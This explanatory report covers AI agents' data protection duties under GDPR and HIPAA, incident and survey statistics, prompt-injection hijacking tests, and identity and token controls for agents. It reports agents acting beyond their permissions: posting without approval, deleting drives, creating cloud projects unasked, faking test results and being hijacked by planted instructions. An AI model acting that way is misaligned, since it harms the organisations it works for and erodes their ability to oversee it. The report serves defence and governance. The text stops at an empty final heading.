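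The AEPD calls this a minimum rule for cybersecurity and a starting point for analysing risk. An agent that follows the rule can still break data protection law. For example, if the clinic closed the inbox to outsiders, the agent could still read far more records than it needed to answer a receptionist's question.

### One read of too many records

The AEPD gives an example similar to the clinic's missing filter. An organisation that wants to know whether an employee is on the guest list for an event could download the whole list, but it would then process every other guest's data as well. Asking the organiser about that employee would serve the same purpose. Reading 40,000 rows of the clinic's database is a failure of minimisation under the GDPR, and the clinic would struggle to justify it because it could likewise have obtained just one row.

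Whether the clinic must also notify the regulator depends on where the data went. If the model runs on the clinic's own computers and the software soon deletes the extra rows, there may have been no unauthorised access to report. But many agents use a model on a supplier's servers, and the software sends the accumulated context, including those rows, to the supplier in the next round of the agent loop. The supplier has then received far too much data even if a proper contract makes it an authorised recipient, and if there is no such contract, the clinic has disclosed 40,000 patients' details to a company that had no right to them.

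Under HIPAA, using more patient data than the minimum necessary can also count as a breach. The clinic would have to assess the risk or show that an exception applied. One exception covers accidental access by a worker acting in good faith and within their authority, if no further improper use follows. This exception was written for people, and it is unclear how it would apply to an agent that chose the query itself.

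A query that retrieves too little can also break the rules. The AEPD describes an agent that looks someone up with a badly formed query, receives incomplete data and treats it as complete, so its later conclusions and actions are wrong. If the booking agent searched only this month's appointments, it might tell a patient with an operation next month that nothing was scheduled. The clinic would have given the patient inaccurate information about their care, even though no data had leaked.

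### One search that names a patient

If a clinic's agent searches the web for a patient's name and diagnosis, the clinic discloses health data to the search company. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing health data unless a specific exception applies. One exception covers providing healthcare, but the clinic would have to show that the search company needed the patient's name for that purpose. Usually the name would not be needed, because the agent could have searched for the medical specialty and the town.

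The search company's legal role would also be a problem for the clinic. If the company were a processor, it would need a contract that limited it to the clinic's instructions, which a public search engine's terms do not normally provide. If it were a separate controller, it could use the data for its own purposes, and the clinic would need a legal basis for giving it a patient's diagnosis.

The result is similar under HIPAA. The search company is not treating the patient, so the treatment exception does not apply, and it has no contract to handle health information for the clinic. Such a disclosure is presumed to be a breach unless the clinic can show a low probability that the data has been compromised. In judging that probability, the clinic must consider at least four factors: what the information was, who received it, whether anyone actually obtained or viewed it, and what the clinic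 has done to reduce the risk. A public search company is unlikely to confirm that it has deleted an individual query.

Small leaks can therefore create a lot of work. If the agent disclosed a patient's details in three searches a day, the clinic would have about 90 possible breaches to assess each month.

### One e-mail to the wrong person

If a clinic e-mails a patient's records to the wrong address, that is a personal data breach under the GDPR, whether the cause was an attack, an error or an agent exceeding its instructions. The clinic must judge how serious the consequences could be. If the agent sent an appointment time to the wrong doctor at a partner hospital, and the doctor confirmed deleting it, the clinic might reasonably decide that a risk to the patient was unlikely. If the agent sent an HIV test result to a stranger, the clinic would have to notify the regulator and almost certainly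 the patient.

Even a regulator can miss the deadline for notifying a data breach. apd.cat's *The AEPD notified a breach five months after learning about it* (2026) reports that on 2 April 2025 the Spanish data protection agency sent a document to the wrong recipient, with attachments containing other people's personal information. The mistake was ordinary, but the agency did not notify the breach until 9 September, more than five months after becoming aware of it and far beyond the 72-hour limit. The report mentions no attacker or AI agent.

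HIPAA's reporting requirements depend on how many patients a breach affects. If the agent e-mailed 300 patients' records to a stranger, the clinic would have to tell those patients within 60 days but could include the breach in its annual report to the health department. If the agent e-mailed all 40,000 records, the clinic would have to notify both the patients and the department within 60 days. It would also have to alert the news media in any state with more than 500 affected residents.

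To prevent these mistakes, the AEPD recommends asking a person to approve sensitive actions before the agent takes them. Its examples of irreversible actions include sending communications, making payments and permanently deleting data. It also suggests requiring the user, where necessary, to take an explicit step before the agent discloses data to third parties or sends it in bulk. The clinic could let the agent send routine confirmations to the address on a patient's record but require approval for attachments and new addresses.

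### Confidential e-mails in Copilot

Many organisations label sensitive e-mails as confidential and set rules that should stop Microsoft 365 Copilot from processing them. In February 2026, BleepingComputer, a technology news site, reported that Copilot's chat feature had been summarising some of these e-mails anyway. The fault involved no attack and affected messages in users' draft and sent folders. Microsoft confirmed the fault, attributed it to an error in its code and began releasing a fix.

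Microsoft said the fault gave no one access to information they were not already authorised to see. If so, an employee who asked Copilot for a summary could already have opened the e-mail, and the incident was less serious as a security matter than EchoLeak, in which an outsider could obtain an employee's data.

Compliance is harder to judge, because permission to read a message is not permission to process it with an AI tool. A clinic might have promised patients that it would keep certain letters out of such tools, or decided that Copilot did not need them. It could then argue that Microsoft, as its processor, had acted outside the clinic's instructions. The outcome would depend on the contract, the settings and what the messages contained, so the incident alone does not prove that any customer broke the law.

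### Meta's internal exposure

In March 2026, the news site The Information reported that an AI agent's advice had led to a data exposure at Meta. An employee had asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a second employee used an agent to analyse it. The agent posted a reply without the second employee's approval. The first employee followed the agent's incorrect advice, which let engineers see company and user data without authorisation for about two hours.

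Accounts differ on how much of this the agent caused. Some news reports said a "rogue" agent had exposed the data. Meta said the agent had only answered a question, and that the engineer could have avoided the problem by checking further. These accounts are partly compatible, since the agent posted without permission but a person made the change that exposed the data.

Meta also said that nobody had mishandled user data, but the incident reportedly made user data visible to unauthorised employees. Meta may have meant that nobody misused the data or took it outside the company. That would reduce the harm, but the incident could still be a breach under the GDPR, whose definition includes unauthorised access by an organisation's own staff. Whether Meta had to notify a regulator would depend on whether the data identified people, whether anyone opened it and how great the risk was.

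Controls that cover only an agent's tool calls, such as limits on what it can change, would not have prevented the exposure, because the employee made the change with their own permissions. The clinic could expose its records in the same way if the booking agent gave a technician bad advice about database settings.

### The breach reported in Spain

In September 2026, the Spanish agency, AEPD, announced its first notification of a personal data breach caused by an attack with an AI agent. The agent belonged to the attacker, not to the affected organisation. According to the organisation's account in AEPD's *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque*, the agent looked for weaknesses in generic files and logged in. It then found flaws in the application without further human direction, which allowed it to change personal data and open invoices.

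All of this comes from the organisation's own notification, which the AEPD had yet to analyse. The agency says the agent used a well-known language model, but cautions that this does not mean anyone had compromised the model or its provider. Qué!'s *El primer ciberataque de IA en España ya está en la AEPD* (2026) reported two days later that the attacker remained unknown and that nobody had confirmed the company's name or identified the model.

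The AEPD sees the case as a sign that attacks of this kind now affect real personal data, but says one notification does not establish a trend. *La Agencia Española de Protección de Datos notifica el primer ataque ejecutado* (Vázquez Paredes, 2026) reports the agency's view that AI makes known techniques faster, larger in scale and more adaptable but does not create new threats.

The affected organisation has the same notification duties whether the attacker used an agent or typed the commands by hand. Its security duties are also the same in principle, although faster attacks may affect what counts as suitable protection. The AEPD's announcement does not establish that the organisation's security was inadequate. Someone changed personal data and opened invoices, but to judge the security, the regulator would need to know what protection was in place and how the agent got past it.

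### Who answers for the failure?

Under the GDPR, only people and organisations can be controllers or processors, so an AI agent cannot be either. The organisation that uses the agent is usually the first to be held responsible, because it decided why and how to process the data. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, holds the controller responsible for choosing a suitable agent, managing its risks and checking its suppliers, even when the agent decides how to carry out a task.

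A supplier can share responsibility or bear most of it. The result depends on what went wrong:

| Failure at the clinic | Who would probably answer |
|---|---|
| The clinic gives the agent access to all records without needing to | The clinic |
| A supplier's faulty software shows one clinic's data to another | The supplier for its security, and the clinic if it chose or supervised the supplier poorly |
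| A supplier uses patient data to train its model without the clinic's permission | Mainly the supplier, which becomes a controller for that use |
| An attacker exploits a flaw that the supplier disclosed and the clinic ignored | The clinic, and possibly the supplier if its product was inadequately secured |

The clinic keeps its own duties even when the supplier is at fault. If a supplier discovers a breach, it must tell the clinic without undue delay. The clinic then has to decide whether to notify the regulator and the patients. If the contract gave the supplier a week to report, the clinic would have little control over how soon patients learn of the breach.

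Under Article 82, patients can claim compensation for harm. A processor is liable only if it broke a duty that the GDPR places on processors or ignored the controller's lawful instructions. When the clinic and its supplier are both responsible for the same harm, a patient can recover the full amount from either one, and whichever pays can then seek the other's share. Patients therefore don't have to work out how much of the harm came from the clinic's permissions and how much from the supplier's software.

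Regulators can also fine either party. Under the GDPR, the maximum fine for breaking the basic principles, including data minimisation, is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For breaking the rules on processors, security and notification, it is €10 million or 2%, again whichever is higher. Regulators consider factors such as how serious the violation was and what was done to limit the harm, so one misdirected e-mail would not normally lead to a fine near these limits.

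HIPAA and PCI DSS also cover both the clinic and its suppliers. US regulators can penalise a supplier directly for certain HIPAA violations, such as failing to secure electronic health information. Under PCI DSS, a clinic that hires a payment company must have a written agreement with it and check its compliance at least once a year. Hiring a compliant company does not make the clinic's own systems compliant, particularly if its agent copies card numbers out of the payment system.

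The company that developed the model may be the clinic's supplier, a supplier to that supplier, or a company with no access to the data. If the clinic ran an open-weight model on its own computers, the developer would not handle the clinic's data, so it would not normally be the clinic's processor. Developers can still face action under other laws. Reuters reported in December 2026 that the European Commission planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI over agents that had reached outside systems.

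The AEPD warns organisations against using human supervision to make up for a badly designed system and then holding the supervising employee responsible when it fails. Supervisors should have clearly assigned duties and the authority, training, information and time to overrule the agent. If an overworked receptionist approves an e-mail to the wrong address, the clinic still has to explain why it relied on that check.

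## How often do these failures happen, and how good are the figures?

No published statistic gives the likelihood that a clinic's booking agent will leak records this year. Security companies, regulators and researchers have published many figures about agents, but they measure different things. Collections of incidents show what kinds of failure happen but not how often, because organisations don't report many of them. Surveys show how many organisations say they have noticed a problem. Controlled tests show how often an attack works under set conditions, but not how often criminals attempt one.

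### Cyera's collection of incidents

In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026), who work for the data security company Cyera, looked for cases in which AI systems had harmed the organisations that used them. They gathered 7,246 public records, dated September 2023 to May 2026, from incident databases, the security press, safety research and developers' online discussions. They used an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, to help clean the records, select relevant cases and group them, and then reviewed the results by hand. They verified 344 cases, including 188 in which an autonomous system harmed an organisation with no outside attacker involved.

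They sorted the incidents by type of damage:

| Type of damage | Cases |
|---|---:|
| Deleted data, code or cloud resources | 65 |
| Weak access controls, bypassed safeguards or excess privileges | 59 |
| Disrupted services or physical systems | 30 |
| Hidden errors, such as invented records or faked test results | 23 |
| Exposed data or passwords | 22 |
| Financial loss | 19 |

Coding agents that could act without confirmation caused most of the deletions. One user reported that Claude Code had deleted large parts of a Windows drive while running unattended for 40 minutes. The financial losses included three separate bills of $47,000 from agents stuck in loops.

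The categories add up to 218, which matches neither 188 nor 344. Halamish and Tokarev also describe the 188 both as cases without an attacker and as cases that involved companies' live systems. These groups may overlap heavily, but they are not the same, so the total is only approximate.

The collection also covers more than AI agents in the usual sense. It includes robotaxis that stopped and stranded their passengers, and a leak of 3.7 million customer records from a Sears chatbot through a publicly accessible database or programming interface. Several other examples are complaints users posted on GitHub. In one, Claude Code reportedly created a new Google Cloud project without permission, but the trigger remained unclear.

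Deletions may top the list partly because they are hard to miss. A missing database can stop a business at once, but a leaked password may go unnoticed, or the company may quietly replace it. Halamish and Tokarev believe organisations greatly under-report leaks and weak access controls for this reason.

The researchers found only 27 cases from January to November 2025, followed by a sharp rise from December, which they link to the spread of coding agents. Cases could have risen without any increase in the risk per agent if the number of agents grew just as fast. Growing press attention could also have made more cases public.

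Cyera has a commercial interest in the subject. Two months after the study, Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) promoted the company's product Agent Guardian as a solution. The collection is still good evidence that agents repeatedly damage real organisations without any attacker, often through deletion.

### Saviynt's survey of security leaders

Saviynt's *2026 CISO AI Risk Report* (2026) draws on a survey of 235 chief information security officers (CISOs), chief information officers and other senior security leaders at US and UK organisations with at least 5,000 employees. Of these, 47% had seen AI agents behave in unintended or unauthorised ways, and 33% had dealt with a security incident or a contained near-miss in the past year. Only 5%, or about 12 people, felt confident they could contain a compromised agent.

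"Unintended behaviour" could mean anything from a badly formatted report to a leaked database, so the 47% is a poor measure of harm. The 5% measures confidence, since nobody tested whether these organisations could stop an agent. The real share with unintended behaviour could be higher than 47%, because 92% of organisations lacked full visibility of their AI systems and may have missed some of it. Saviynt's definition of "AI" includes agents, copilots and other applications built on language models, so respondents may have had different systems in mind.

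The report gives a margin of error of 6.4 percentage points, which would put the 47% between about 41% and 53%. That margin allows for chance variation in a random sample, but not for the wording of the questions or the possibility that people with a problem were more willing to answer. The report also gives the share of organisations that govern at least half of their AI identities like human users as 17% in one place and 19% in another. Saviynt sells tools for managing identities and access, the remedy the report recommends.

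### Why other surveys give different figures

AIwire's *SailPoint Research Reveals AI Agents as Enterprise Security Blind Spot* (2025) covers a survey for SailPoint, another identity company, which found a much higher figure on a very similar question. Intelligibberish's *88% of Organizations Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports an even higher figure, from a survey that included suspected as well as confirmed incidents. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, published *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026). IBM publishes an annual report on the cost of data breaches.

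| Source | What organisations reported | Share |
|---|---|---:|
| Intelligibberish | Confirmed or suspected agent security incidents | 88% |
| AIwire | Unintended actions by agents | 80% |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Agents exceeding their intended scope | More than half |
| Cloud Security Alliance | An agent-related security incident | Nearly half |
| Saviynt | Unintended or unauthorised agent behaviour | 47% |
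| Saviynt | An incident or contained near-miss in the past year | 33% |
| IBM | An attack on AI models or applications | About 20% |

Much of the variation between these figures probably comes from differing definitions. An agent that opens the wrong folder has exceeded its scope, but few companies would call that a security incident, and IBM's figure covers only incidents that involve an attack. Definitions cannot easily explain the gap between 80% and 47% for unintended actions, but those two surveys asked different people in different years, and neither sample necessarily represents organisations in general.

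Sponsors can also influence a survey's questions. In another survey, of 418 IT and security professionals, the Cloud Security Alliance found that 82% of organisations had unknown agents in their systems. Token Security, which sells software for discovering agents, paid for that survey and helped write the questionnaire. A company is more likely to pay for questions about a problem it can solve, though this doesn't make the answers false.

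IBM reports that 92% of the organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls for AI. Judging whether poor controls lead to breaches requires a comparison with organisations that had no breach. In Saviynt's survey, 86% of security leaders lacked access policies for AI or did not fully enforce them. The two surveys asked different questions, but if weak controls are that common everywhere, 92% may be only slightly above the normal rate.

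ComplexDiscovery's *When the Agent Goes Off-Script* describes a survey of 250 IT and security leaders by the security company HiddenLayer, in which agents accounted for more than one in eight reported AI breaches. This is a share of breaches, so it does not show what proportion of agents were involved in one. Nearly a third of the organisations did not know whether they had suffered an AI breach in the previous year.

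### Regulators, cyber agencies and annual breach reports

Independent bodies have published little that helps check the vendors' figures. Spain's AEPD announced the first breach reported to it that involved an AI agent only in September 2026, and that agent belonged to the attacker. The six cyber agencies' joint guidance relies on hypothetical examples and does not estimate how often such failures occur.

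Verizon, a telecommunications company, publishes one of the largest annual studies of data breaches. The 2026 edition covers more than 31,000 security incidents, including over 22,000 confirmed breaches, in 145 countries. According to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), 31% of breaches began with attackers exploiting a software flaw, and employees' use of unapproved AI tools tripled to 45%. Neither figure counts hijacked agents. The report's data are from 2025, as Verizon acknowledges, so it misses most of the rise that Cyera describes.

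The AI section of Verizon's report covers how criminals use AI. Security Boulevard's *The AI Governance Gap* explains that the section is based on a study of 793 attackers, carried out with Anthropic. It therefore can't be used to estimate how often criminals take over other people's agents.

Figures can also change meaning as others repeat them. *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026), from Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, attributes 31% of breaches to AI-assisted attacks in its headline. Verizon's 31% is the share of breaches that began with a software flaw, whether or not the attacker used AI.

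Breach statistics may also include agent failures under ordinary causes. If the clinic's agent sent test results to the wrong address, the clinic might report a misdirected e-mail. A regulator that didn't ask what had sent the message would count the incident with human mistakes.

### How often hijacking works in tests

One widely repeated test result is that attacks on agents succeed 81% of the time. IDMWORKS, an identity consultancy, cited it in 2026 as evidence that organisations need to act urgently. The figure dates from January 2025 and is for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model Anthropic released in October 2024.

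NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes a test in which staff at the US standards institute gave an AI agent simulated office tasks and planted malicious instructions in the data it had to read. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. NIST and the UK's AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for the agent's model and tried them on tasks they had not used in development. The best of these succeeded 81% of the time. The experiment showed that a model can do well against known attacks and badly against new ones. That lesson is still useful, but the 81% figure does not describe current models.

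Repeating an attack also made it much more likely to succeed. NIST tried to make the agent carry out five harmful tasks, such as sending a security code to a stranger. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt at each task and 80% with 25 attempts.

Public competitions provide much larger samples. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which 22 models faced 1.8 million attacks. More than 60,000 of the attacks, about 3%, succeeded. The organisers then used this data to build a benchmark on which attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time. The competition rate is much lower because it includes all the failed attempts.

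The later competition run by Dziemian and colleagues had 464 participants. Their success rate was highest against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5% of attempts, and lowest against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts. However, they hijacked Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. A company would care more about the rate per attempt if it faced one careless attacker, and more about the number of scenarios if the attacker was determined.

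NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more capable models were not consistently safer. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models also tended to work on less resistant ones. When the organisers reran the 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 against the other models, they succeeded 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. An attacker who develops a method against a resistant model may therefore be able to reuse it on many agents.

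Newer models have scored much better on some tests. VentureBeat and a summary called *Prompt Injection Robustness* give results for two of Anthropic's 2026 models, Claude Opus 4.6 and the later Mythos Preview:

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---:|---:|
| Operating a computer screen, one attempt | 17.8% | 0.43% |
| Using a web browser, without added safeguards | 80.41% | 0.68% |
| Using a web browser, with added safeguards | 7.43% | 0.00% |

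The 0.68% figure comes from one success in 148 tests. With so few successes, the true rate under the same conditions could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 4%.

The type of work matters as much as the model. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attacks on Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed. When the model operated a computer screen, the chance that at least one attack had succeeded reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards. A low attack success rate in coding would therefore be little help to the clinic in judging a booking agent that reads e-mails and opens web pages.

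Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, had a 0.41% attack success rate on a coding test with 200 attempts per scenario, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied (2026). Fable 5.1 scored 1.0% or less on a different benchmark, although a specially trained attacker did far better against it. Newer scores exist. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews Anthropic's November safety report, which has a section on prompt injection.

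These recent figures all come from Anthropic's reports on its own models, and outsiders sometimes interpret those reports differently. Anthropic highlighted that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an outside benchmark for prompt injection. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, concluded that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking such attacks. Both can be true, because a model can improve on one test and get worse on another.

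### Why nobody can calculate a rate per agent

We can't calculate a failure rate without knowing how many agents were running, and nobody knows that. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* found that only 47% of CISOs were confident they could identify every agent in their own organisation. If Cyera's 188 cases came from 100,000 agents, about one agent in 530 caused damage, but if they came from 10 million, it was about one in 53,000.

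Surveys that count affected organisations do not show how often individual agents misbehave. Saviynt's figure of 47% could reflect very different rates per agent. If every company had 63 agents, and each agent independently had a 1% chance of misbehaving in a year, about 47% of companies would see at least one case. If every company had only one agent, the same survey result would mean that 47% of agents had misbehaved.

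Counts of these failures may be too low because organisations miss some incidents and keep others quiet, or too high because collections can count demonstrations as real breaches. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agents Cause Data Breaches and Accelerate Cyberattacks*, another AI-written entry in the incident monitor, classifies an article about both experiments and ongoing attacks as a single incident in which harm had occurred. Cyera used OECD data as one of its sources, so the accuracy of its count depends on how well Claude and the researchers filtered out such cases.

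There is also no agreed way to count agents. Saviynt's figures include copilots, IBM counts attacks on any AI model or application, and Cyera's cases include robotaxis. Even with a strict definition, an assistant that serves 1,000 employees could count as one agent or as 1,000. An agent that runs for ten minutes a week also has far fewer chances to fail than one that answers e-mail all day.

The rate of failures from attacks would also depend on how often criminals try. A model that resists 99.9% of attempts may never fail at a clinic that nobody targets, but may fail repeatedly at a company that receives thousands of malicious messages.

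The clinic could measure its own agent's failure rate more easily, because it knows how many bookings the agent handles. If it checked 25,000 bookings and found no improper disclosures, it could be fairly confident that the true rate was below about one in 8,000. That estimate would hold only while the agent's model, permissions and incoming messages stayed much the same, and a single determined attacker could invalidate it.

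## How can a system tell which agent is acting, and on whose authority?

In Okta's survey, fewer than half of security chiefs were confident that they could identify every agent in their organisation. The same problem arises with each request. The clinic's patient database can apply the right limits to a query only if it can identify which program sent it and on whose behalf.

A system needs three separate checks to tell which agent is acting and on whose authority. Identification establishes which person or program the sender of a request claims to be. Authentication tests that claim, usually by requiring something only the real sender could supply, such as a password or a signature made with a secret key. Authorisation decides what that sender may do. A thief who copies the booking agent's key defeats authentication. An agent that can read 40,000 records when it needs only one has an authorisation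 problem, which a stronger key will not fix.

### What a borrowed login hides

The quickest way to connect an agent is to give it somebody's password. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, reports that this has quickly become common, both at work and at home. Suppose a clinic receptionist gives the booking agent her login. The database then can't distinguish her queries from the agent's. If someone alters a patient's record, the receptionist can plausibly say that the agent did it, and the clinic can't prove otherwise. Security engineers call the missing property non-repudiation, and NIST considers it especially important for payments and health information.

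If the agent shares a service account with the reporting software, the database can't distinguish between the two programs or identify which receptionist asked for the record.

| How the agent connects | Who the database sees | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| With Priya's password | Priya | The agent has all her access, and its actions look like hers |
| Through the shared account | The reporting software | Nobody can tell which program or person was responsible |
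| With its own identity, on Priya's behalf | The booking agent, acting for Priya | The clinic has to run a service that issues tokens |

Borrowed logins also make an agent hard to switch off. If the agent misbehaves, the clinic can change Priya's password, but that locks her out as well. Closing the shared account would stop the reports.

Agents that run on an employee's own computer often have this problem by default, because they start under the employee's account. NIST expects such agents to remain common and suggests confining them to a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where they can run code without reaching everything else. It considers consumers' agents a harder problem, because a shop or bank has little control over an agent that a customer uses and may not notice that it is dealing with one. NIST thinks people will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also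 easy.

### Delegation at the clinic, step by step

Delegation gives an agent authority to act for a particular user and keeps both identities visible. The alternative is impersonation, in which other systems cannot distinguish the agent from the user. At the clinic, delegation might work like this:

1. Priya signs in at 9:00 with her password and a code from her phone. The clinic's identity provider, the system that checks staff logins, issues a token for her session.
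2. She opens patient 1842's record and asks the agent to move his appointment.
3. The agent's software proves its own identity with a secret key that no person uses.
4. The software sends this proof and Priya's session token to the clinic's token service, and asks for permission to move one appointment.
5. The token service checks that Priya's session is valid, that the clinic has registered the agent, that the agent may act for reception staff, and that Priya could make the change herself.
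6. The token service issues a new token that lasts five minutes.
7. The agent's software attaches the token to its request. The appointment service checks the token and moves the appointment.

The new token might contain these fields:

| Field | Content | Technical name |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The clinic's token service | `iss` |
| User | Priya | `sub` |
| Agent | The booking agent | `act` |
| Service | The appointment service only | `aud` |
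| Purpose | Move one appointment for patient 1842 | `authorization_details` |
| Issued | 9:00 | `iat` |
| Expires | 9:05 | `exp` |
| Agent's key | A fingerprint of the key the agent must use | `cnf` |
| Serial number | A code unique to this token | `jti` |

The token service signs all the fields together. If anyone changes 1842 to 1843, the signature no longer matches and the appointment service rejects the token. A signature does not hide the contents, though. Anyone who obtains a copy of the token can read it in many cases, so the clinic should not put a diagnosis in the purpose field.

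The token should stay in the agent's software and out of the model's context, so that an injected instruction cannot make the model reveal it. When the agent needs to e-mail the patient, its software requests a separate token for the mail server. The mail server would reject the appointment token because that token's service field names a different system.

Sometimes the agent has no obvious user to act for. If a booking request arrives at 3 a.m., when nobody is signed in, the agent would have to act on its own authority. The clinic could give it a weaker token for such cases, perhaps one that lets it draft a reply but not send it. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* describes the opposite problem, where an agent acts for several people within one task. A booking might involve both a receptionist's request and a change to a doctor's private calendar, which Priya's authority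 does not cover.

### OAuth and token exchange

OAuth 2.0, a standard from 2012, lets a person give a program limited access to an account without handing over the password. Anyone who has clicked "allow" to let a calendar app read their e-mail has probably used it. The program receives an access token and often a refresh token, which it can use to get new access tokens without asking the person again.

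Ordinary OAuth was designed for one user and one application. RFC 8693, published in 2020, adds the exchange in the clinic's fourth step, where a program trades a token representing the user and another representing itself for a new one. It also defines the field that names the agent. If the booking agent passes work to a second agent, the resulting token can name the second agent as the current one and list the booking agent as an earlier one. Under the standard, earlier names are only informational, so a service decides access based on the user and the current agent.

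Token exchange narrows permissions only if the organisation configures the token service to do so. In the earlier invoice example, a user authorised an agent only to read, but a finance agent further down the chain made a payment. A token service could have prevented this by refusing to exchange a read-only token for one that allowed payments. NIST points to a draft standard, Transaction Tokens, which is meant to carry the original limits along a chain of people and agents.

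OAuth permissions have traditionally been broad labels, such as "read and write appointments". A newer extension, Rich Authorization Requests, lets the clinic's token include the detailed purpose. This restricts access only if the appointment service can interpret and enforce that detail. Otherwise, a token specifying patient 1842 still gives access to every patient's appointments.

### Tokens that only their holder can use

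Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. RFC 9449, published in 2023, defines a method called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) that ties a token to a secret key.

The agent's software creates a linked pair of keys, one secret and one public. The token service puts a fingerprint of the public key into the token. With every request, the software uses the secret key to sign a short message that includes the web address, the type of request, the time and a fingerprint of the token. The receiving service checks that the signature matches the key named in the token. Someone who finds the token in a log file can't produce a valid signature, and a signature copied from one request won't work for a different address.

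According to NIST, requiring requests to be signed with a secret key tied to the token defeats many kinds of token theft. It does not help if the attacker steals the key along with the token, or takes over the computer that holds both. It also does not stop an agent compromised by prompt injection, because its software will sign the attacker's request with the correct key.

### Identities for software

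The agent has to prove its identity before it can get any token, but storing a password to do so would bring back the original risk. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a standard for giving programs identities without stored passwords. Its companion software, SPIRE, runs a small helper on each machine.

When the booking agent starts, the helper queries the operating system to identify the program. It might check which account started the program, where it is running and which software package it came from. SPIRE compares the results with entries that the clinic's administrators have registered. If they match, it issues a certificate with a name such as `spiffe://clinic.example/booking-agent`. SPIRE replaces the certificate automatically. Each one typically lasts about an hour, so a thief could not use a copy found in last month's backup.

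The certificate proves which program is running but very little about how it will behave. The booking agent would get the same certificate after reading a malicious e-mail, because the program has not changed. Two copies of the agent that match the same entry also share a name, so an organisation has to register them separately to tell them apart.

SCIM, the System for Cross-domain Identity Management, manages the accounts themselves. When the clinic adds an agent, its identity system can use SCIM to create the agent's accounts in the mail system and the appointment service, and to remove them when the clinic retires the agent. Booth and colleagues describe SCIM as a possible way to manage agents' identities but note that it doesn't authenticate anyone or grant permissions. After an account is closed through SCIM, its existing tokens may still work until they expire, unless the service cancels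 them.

### The Model Context Protocol's rules

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) uses OAuth to control agents' access to tools over the internet. A tool server must check the token sent with each request. Since June 2025, the protocol has required the agent's software to state which server it wants a token for, and each server to reject tokens meant for another.

A server must also not pass the agent's token on to another service. Suppose the clinic used an MCP server to reach its mail provider. If the server forwarded the agent's token, the mail provider could mistake the server for the agent, and a dishonest server could use the token for itself. The server must instead get its own token for the mail provider. The rules also forbid putting tokens in query strings, because many programs keep copies of web addresses.

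These rules leave some gaps. Authorisation is optional in the protocol, so a tool server can lack it. A server that runs on the user's own computer usually takes its credentials from that computer's settings instead. The rules also do not require a token to name both the user and the agent, so an organisation that wants both names has to set up its token service to include them.

Tool servers can also ask the user for more information through the agent, a feature called elicitation. This is useful when a request is unclear, but NIST warns that a server could use it to ask for a password, and the agent could then impersonate the user. MCP's documentation advises against using elicitation for sensitive information.

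### Expiry and revocation

An organisation that discovers a stolen token has to make every service stop accepting it. This can be slow because many services check only the token's signature and expiry time, without contacting the token service. Checking locally is fast and works even when the token service is down, but it means a cancelled token will be accepted until it expires. Checking each request with the token service makes cancellation almost immediate, but adds delay and creates a single point of failure.

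The usual compromise is to give tokens a short lifetime. If the clinic's tokens last five minutes, a cancelled one works for five minutes at most. That is still long enough to do serious damage, as the nine-second deletion at PocketOS showed. Short lifetimes protect better against thieves who find old tokens in files than against attackers who control a running agent, since the agent can keep requesting new ones.

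An access token that lasts five minutes offers little protection if a thief also has a refresh token that works for a year. In September 2026, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines, developed with the US cyber security agency CISA, on protecting tokens from misuse. The guidelines cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens, according to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026).

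### The theft of Drift's tokens

Salesloft's Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many companies connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records, so that it could save what it learned. Drift held OAuth tokens for these connections, and in August 2025 attackers used stolen tokens to take data from Salesloft's customers.

According to Salesloft's account, which is based on an investigation by the security company Mandiant, the break-in began months earlier. Between March and June, the attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, where they downloaded code and added a guest user. They later entered Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens. The tokens worked without the chat agent, so the attackers didn't have to deceive it.

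Google's Threat Intelligence Group found that the attackers exported large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce systems from 8 August to at least 18 August. The data included customer accounts, user details and support cases. The attackers then searched it for passwords and for keys to other cloud services, so one stolen token could lead to several more break-ins. Google later reported that the attackers also used tokens for Drift's e-mail connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

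Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, reported that the attackers exported the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare searched the stolen text, found 104 of its own access tokens and replaced them all. It saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

Google told reporters that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected, but it did not say that the attackers had taken data from every one of them.

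On 20 August, 12 days after the thefts began, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. Salesforce also removed Drift from its app marketplace. Google initially believed only the Salesforce connection was affected, but on 28 August it advised customers to treat every token Drift stored as compromised. By then, Google had revoked the tokens for Drift's e-mail connection and switched that connection off in Google Workspace. Salesloft took Drift offline in early September.

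### Which controls would have helped?

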